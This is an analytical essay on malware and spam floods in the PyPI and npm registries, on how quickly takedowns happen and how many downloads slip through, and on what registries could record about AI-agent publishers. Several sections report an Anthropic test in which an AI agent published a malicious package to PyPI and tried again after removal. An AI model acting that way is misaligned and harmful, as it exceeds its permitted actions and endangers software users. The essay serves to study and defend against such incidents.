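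The suspension therefore removed the stealer from PyPI but didn't protect the people who used the seller's programs. It did give defenders one address to block instead of a new package name every few hours. Before the suspension, the seller had used an ordinary script to republish the stealer after each removal, three years before the AI agent in Anthropic's test tried to publish a second package after losing its first.

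PyPI suspended registration again on March 28, 2024, and also suspended the creation of new projects. The suspension lasted from 02:16 to 12:56 UTC, according to Python Infrastructure's *PyPI New User Registration and New Project Creation Temporarily Suspended* (2024). *CHASE* (2026), a paper on using AI to analyse malicious packages, reports that attackers had been uploading malware under misspelled names of popular packages. At the rate of 700 to 800 new projects a day that PyPI reported in 2026, a pause of that length would delay more than 300 projects, most of them presumably legitimate.

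Closing registration may not stop a flood of packages that is already under way. The people behind the inbox.ru flood opened their last large batch of accounts two days before publishing anything, so they could have continued from the accounts they already had if PyPI had closed only registration when the projects began to appear. Suspending new projects would have stopped the flood while still letting owners of existing projects release new versions.

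### Junk packages on npm

npm has had much larger floods. In November 2025 researchers drew attention to tens of thousands of junk packages with names made from Indonesian first names and dishes, such as "andi-rendang23-breki". The campaign became known as IndonesianFoods. Endor Labs, a security firm, counted more than 43,000 packages, about 1% of everything on npm, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of fake packages flood npm registry in major attack*. OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages, counted 86,000, and Kaspersky's *Spam packages in npm* put the total at 89,000.

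The packages contained a script that published a new package under an invented name every seven seconds, fast enough for one account to publish 86,000 in a week. Endor Labs found that the uploads had taken almost two years, so the script can't have run continuously.

The flood of packages on npm was one of the largest on any registry. In *Automated Package-Publication Incident IndonesianFoods in the NPM Ecosystem*, Thoemmes attributes it to an outdated script left over from a defunct scheme that paid developers in cryptocurrency, not to the worm described in early reports. The packages posed little immediate danger, but they cluttered search results and used up npm's resources.

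The two floods call for different remedies. The npm campaign used at least eleven accounts, with thousands of packages for each known account. A cap of 20 new packages per account per day would have held those eleven accounts to 220 a day in total. On PyPI, about 250 accounts published some 1,500 projects over two weeks, or roughly six each. The same cap would hardly have affected them, so PyPI would have had to notice that the accounts were linked.

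### How long malware stays up

Older studies found that malicious packages often stayed available for months. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) gathered 174 malicious packages from npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. The median package was available for 67 days before anyone reported it publicly, and the mean was 209 days because a few packages lasted for years. The longest, an abandoned npm package that someone had taken over, went unreported for 1,216 days.

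*Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) found that a fifth of the malware it examined had lasted more than 400 days. It attributed this to the registries' reliance on users to find malware. As of August 2019, none of the three registries it studied had said that it used automated analysis or human review to check packages.

Registries and security firms now scan far more, and the recent cases that lasted only hours reflect this. But the old figures and the new cases aren't directly comparable. A study of known malware leaves out packages that nobody has discovered yet, so it understates the typical lifetime. It may also leave out packages that a registry removed within minutes without publishing a notice, which would overstate it. To find out whether removal has become faster, someone would have to apply the same rules to every removal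 in each year.

Some malware still lasts for years. A package that stole login credentials for Amazon's cloud service stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, according to *CHASE*. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious npm packages that attackers had published since August 2023. Public warnings didn't cover all eight, according to eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026). A company that checks its software against those warnings could have missed some of the packages.

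A package's popularity can matter more than the time it spends online:

| Malicious release | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Credential stealer on PyPI | About three years and eight months | 37,100 |
| Eight npm packages | Up to three years | 40,000 |
| Stolen LiteLLM releases on PyPI | 2 hours and 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |

LiteLLM had more downloads in an afternoon than the other two cases had in years, because automated systems were already installing it by name millions of times a week. A new account's first package has no such installations, so an hour's delay in removing it usually does much less damage than the same delay in removing a hijacked release.

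### Fifteen systems in about an hour

The malicious package in Anthropic's test came from a new account, and Anthropic first reported that 15 systems ran it in about an hour. If the installations came at a steady rate, about one every four minutes, only two or three systems would have installed the package had PyPI removed it after ten minutes.

Anthropic's one-hour figure is open to question. In *Edition 14* of a newsletter, the journalist Hakan (2026) checked PyPI's public change log after another researcher identified the package as mlflow-ui. The log for July 18 shows that PyPI quarantined the project within 18 minutes of its publication. Anthropic may have counted the time until a later step, such as deletion. If all 15 installations happened at a steady rate in the first 18 minutes, about eight would have come in the first ten minutes.

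The installation rate was probably not steady in either case, because the 15 systems apparently all belonged to security vendors that install new releases automatically. Their installations probably came in a burst at the start, and perhaps again each time the agent published a new version. The last row below uses invented numbers to show the effect.

| Assumption | Installed in the first ten minutes | Spared by removal at that point |
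|---|---|---|
| Steady rate for 60 minutes | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Steady rate for 18 minutes | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| Twelve scanners in the first five minutes, three other systems spread over the rest of the hour | 12.3 | 2.7 |

Scanners also differ from other victims because their installing a package may be what leads to its removal, so faster removal would mainly protect whoever comes after them. In this case, that may have been only the simulated company the agent was trying to reach.

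A steady download rate is a much better assumption for LiteLLM. More than 119,000 downloads in 152 minutes is nearly 800 a minute, which fits PyPI's estimate that the package normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute, of which 40–50% request the newest version. At that rate, if PyPI had quarantined the project after ten minutes, it would have had about 8,000 downloads.

However, the number of downloads can differ from the number of infected computers. Hakan found 19 downloads of mlflow-ui that day through pip, Python's standard installer, while Anthropic counted 15 systems. One machine may have downloaded several versions, and another may have downloaded the package without running it.

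### What removals reveal about AI agents

Public takedown records contain very little information about who or what opened an account. The OSV (2025) entry for one of the junk npm packages lists the affected versions, the time of the report and the tool that reported the package, Amazon Inspector, but not whether a person, a script or an AI agent published it. PyPI's change log listed the account behind mlflow-ui as "skydev-mirror-7719", which looks automated, but a person could easily choose that name.

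Anthropic's July disclosure didn't name the agent's package, mlflow-ui, and security firms tried to identify it from such records. Corgea judged a different PyPI package, anthropickit, to be a highly plausible match, but warned that Anthropic hadn't confirmed it. Corgea also reported that another firm, Aikido, had independently reached the same view. Both firms picked the wrong package even though they knew that an agent had published malware on PyPI, how long it had stayed up and how many systems had run it.

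An account's speed isn't a reliable sign of an AI agent either. The inbox.ru registrations and the npm flood were plainly automated, but a short script could have done either. The one package known to have come from an AI agent was published from a single account after the agent had spent hours searching for a mailbox, and its removal looked routine. If researchers counted floods as evidence of AI agents, they would probably include many scripts and miss agents like this one.

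A removal described as "automatic" may still have started with a person's report. Anthropic credits PyPI's security systems, while Heute's *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026) reports that a security expert in Vienna discovered the malware and warned others. Both accounts can be true, since reports from trusted people can trigger PyPI's automatic quarantine.

A registry can still learn from takedowns which kinds of harm get through, how long they last and who notices them. But takedowns don't reveal what share of harmful accounts AI agents run, so a registry can't use them to judge whether a rule aimed at agents would have prevented much harm. If removals rose after such a rule took effect, the cause could be more attacks, better scanning or a single spammer using a script.

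### What a registry would have to record

A registry could start with facts it already has or could easily collect. For each removal it could publish:

- when the account opened, when it first uploaded something, and when the first report, the quarantine and the deletion followed;
- whether a scanner, a user or the registry's own staff noticed the problem first;
- how many linked accounts it closed at the same time;
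- how many downloads came from ordinary installers, leaving out mirrors and known scanners;
- whether it later reversed the decision.

The registry could also record what it knows about the operator: the account declared an agent, an operator or model provider later confirmed one, the registry only suspects one, or it doesn't know. Most entries would probably fall in the last group at first. This record would still be more useful than a guess based on typing speed or a strange username, because readers could see how much of the total rests on evidence.

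A registry could reduce the unknown share by drawing a random sample of removed accounts and sending their usernames and package names to the large model providers. The providers could search their logs and return only the number of matches. Finding no matches among 300 accounts would suggest that their models had run at most about 1% of removed accounts. This assumes that the providers keep suitable logs and search them well. Anthropic's first search of its own transcripts missed one of the four incidents it eventually found. The count would also exclude agents running on open models.

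The registry would need a comparable figure for accounts it hadn't removed. Agents running 10% of removed accounts would look dangerous if they ran only 1% of all new accounts, but no worse than anyone else if they ran 10% of those too. Getting it by sending ordinary users' names to AI companies would be hard to justify. A voluntary declaration at sign-up would give a rough count with less intrusion, and a survey of new publishers could help show how many agents the declarations miss.

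Some of these records could help attackers or expose innocent people. A registry can publish times and totals without network addresses, and wait a few weeks before describing how it detected a campaign. Its totals should also show which decisions it reversed, so that a developer whose account it closed by mistake isn't still counted as an attacker.
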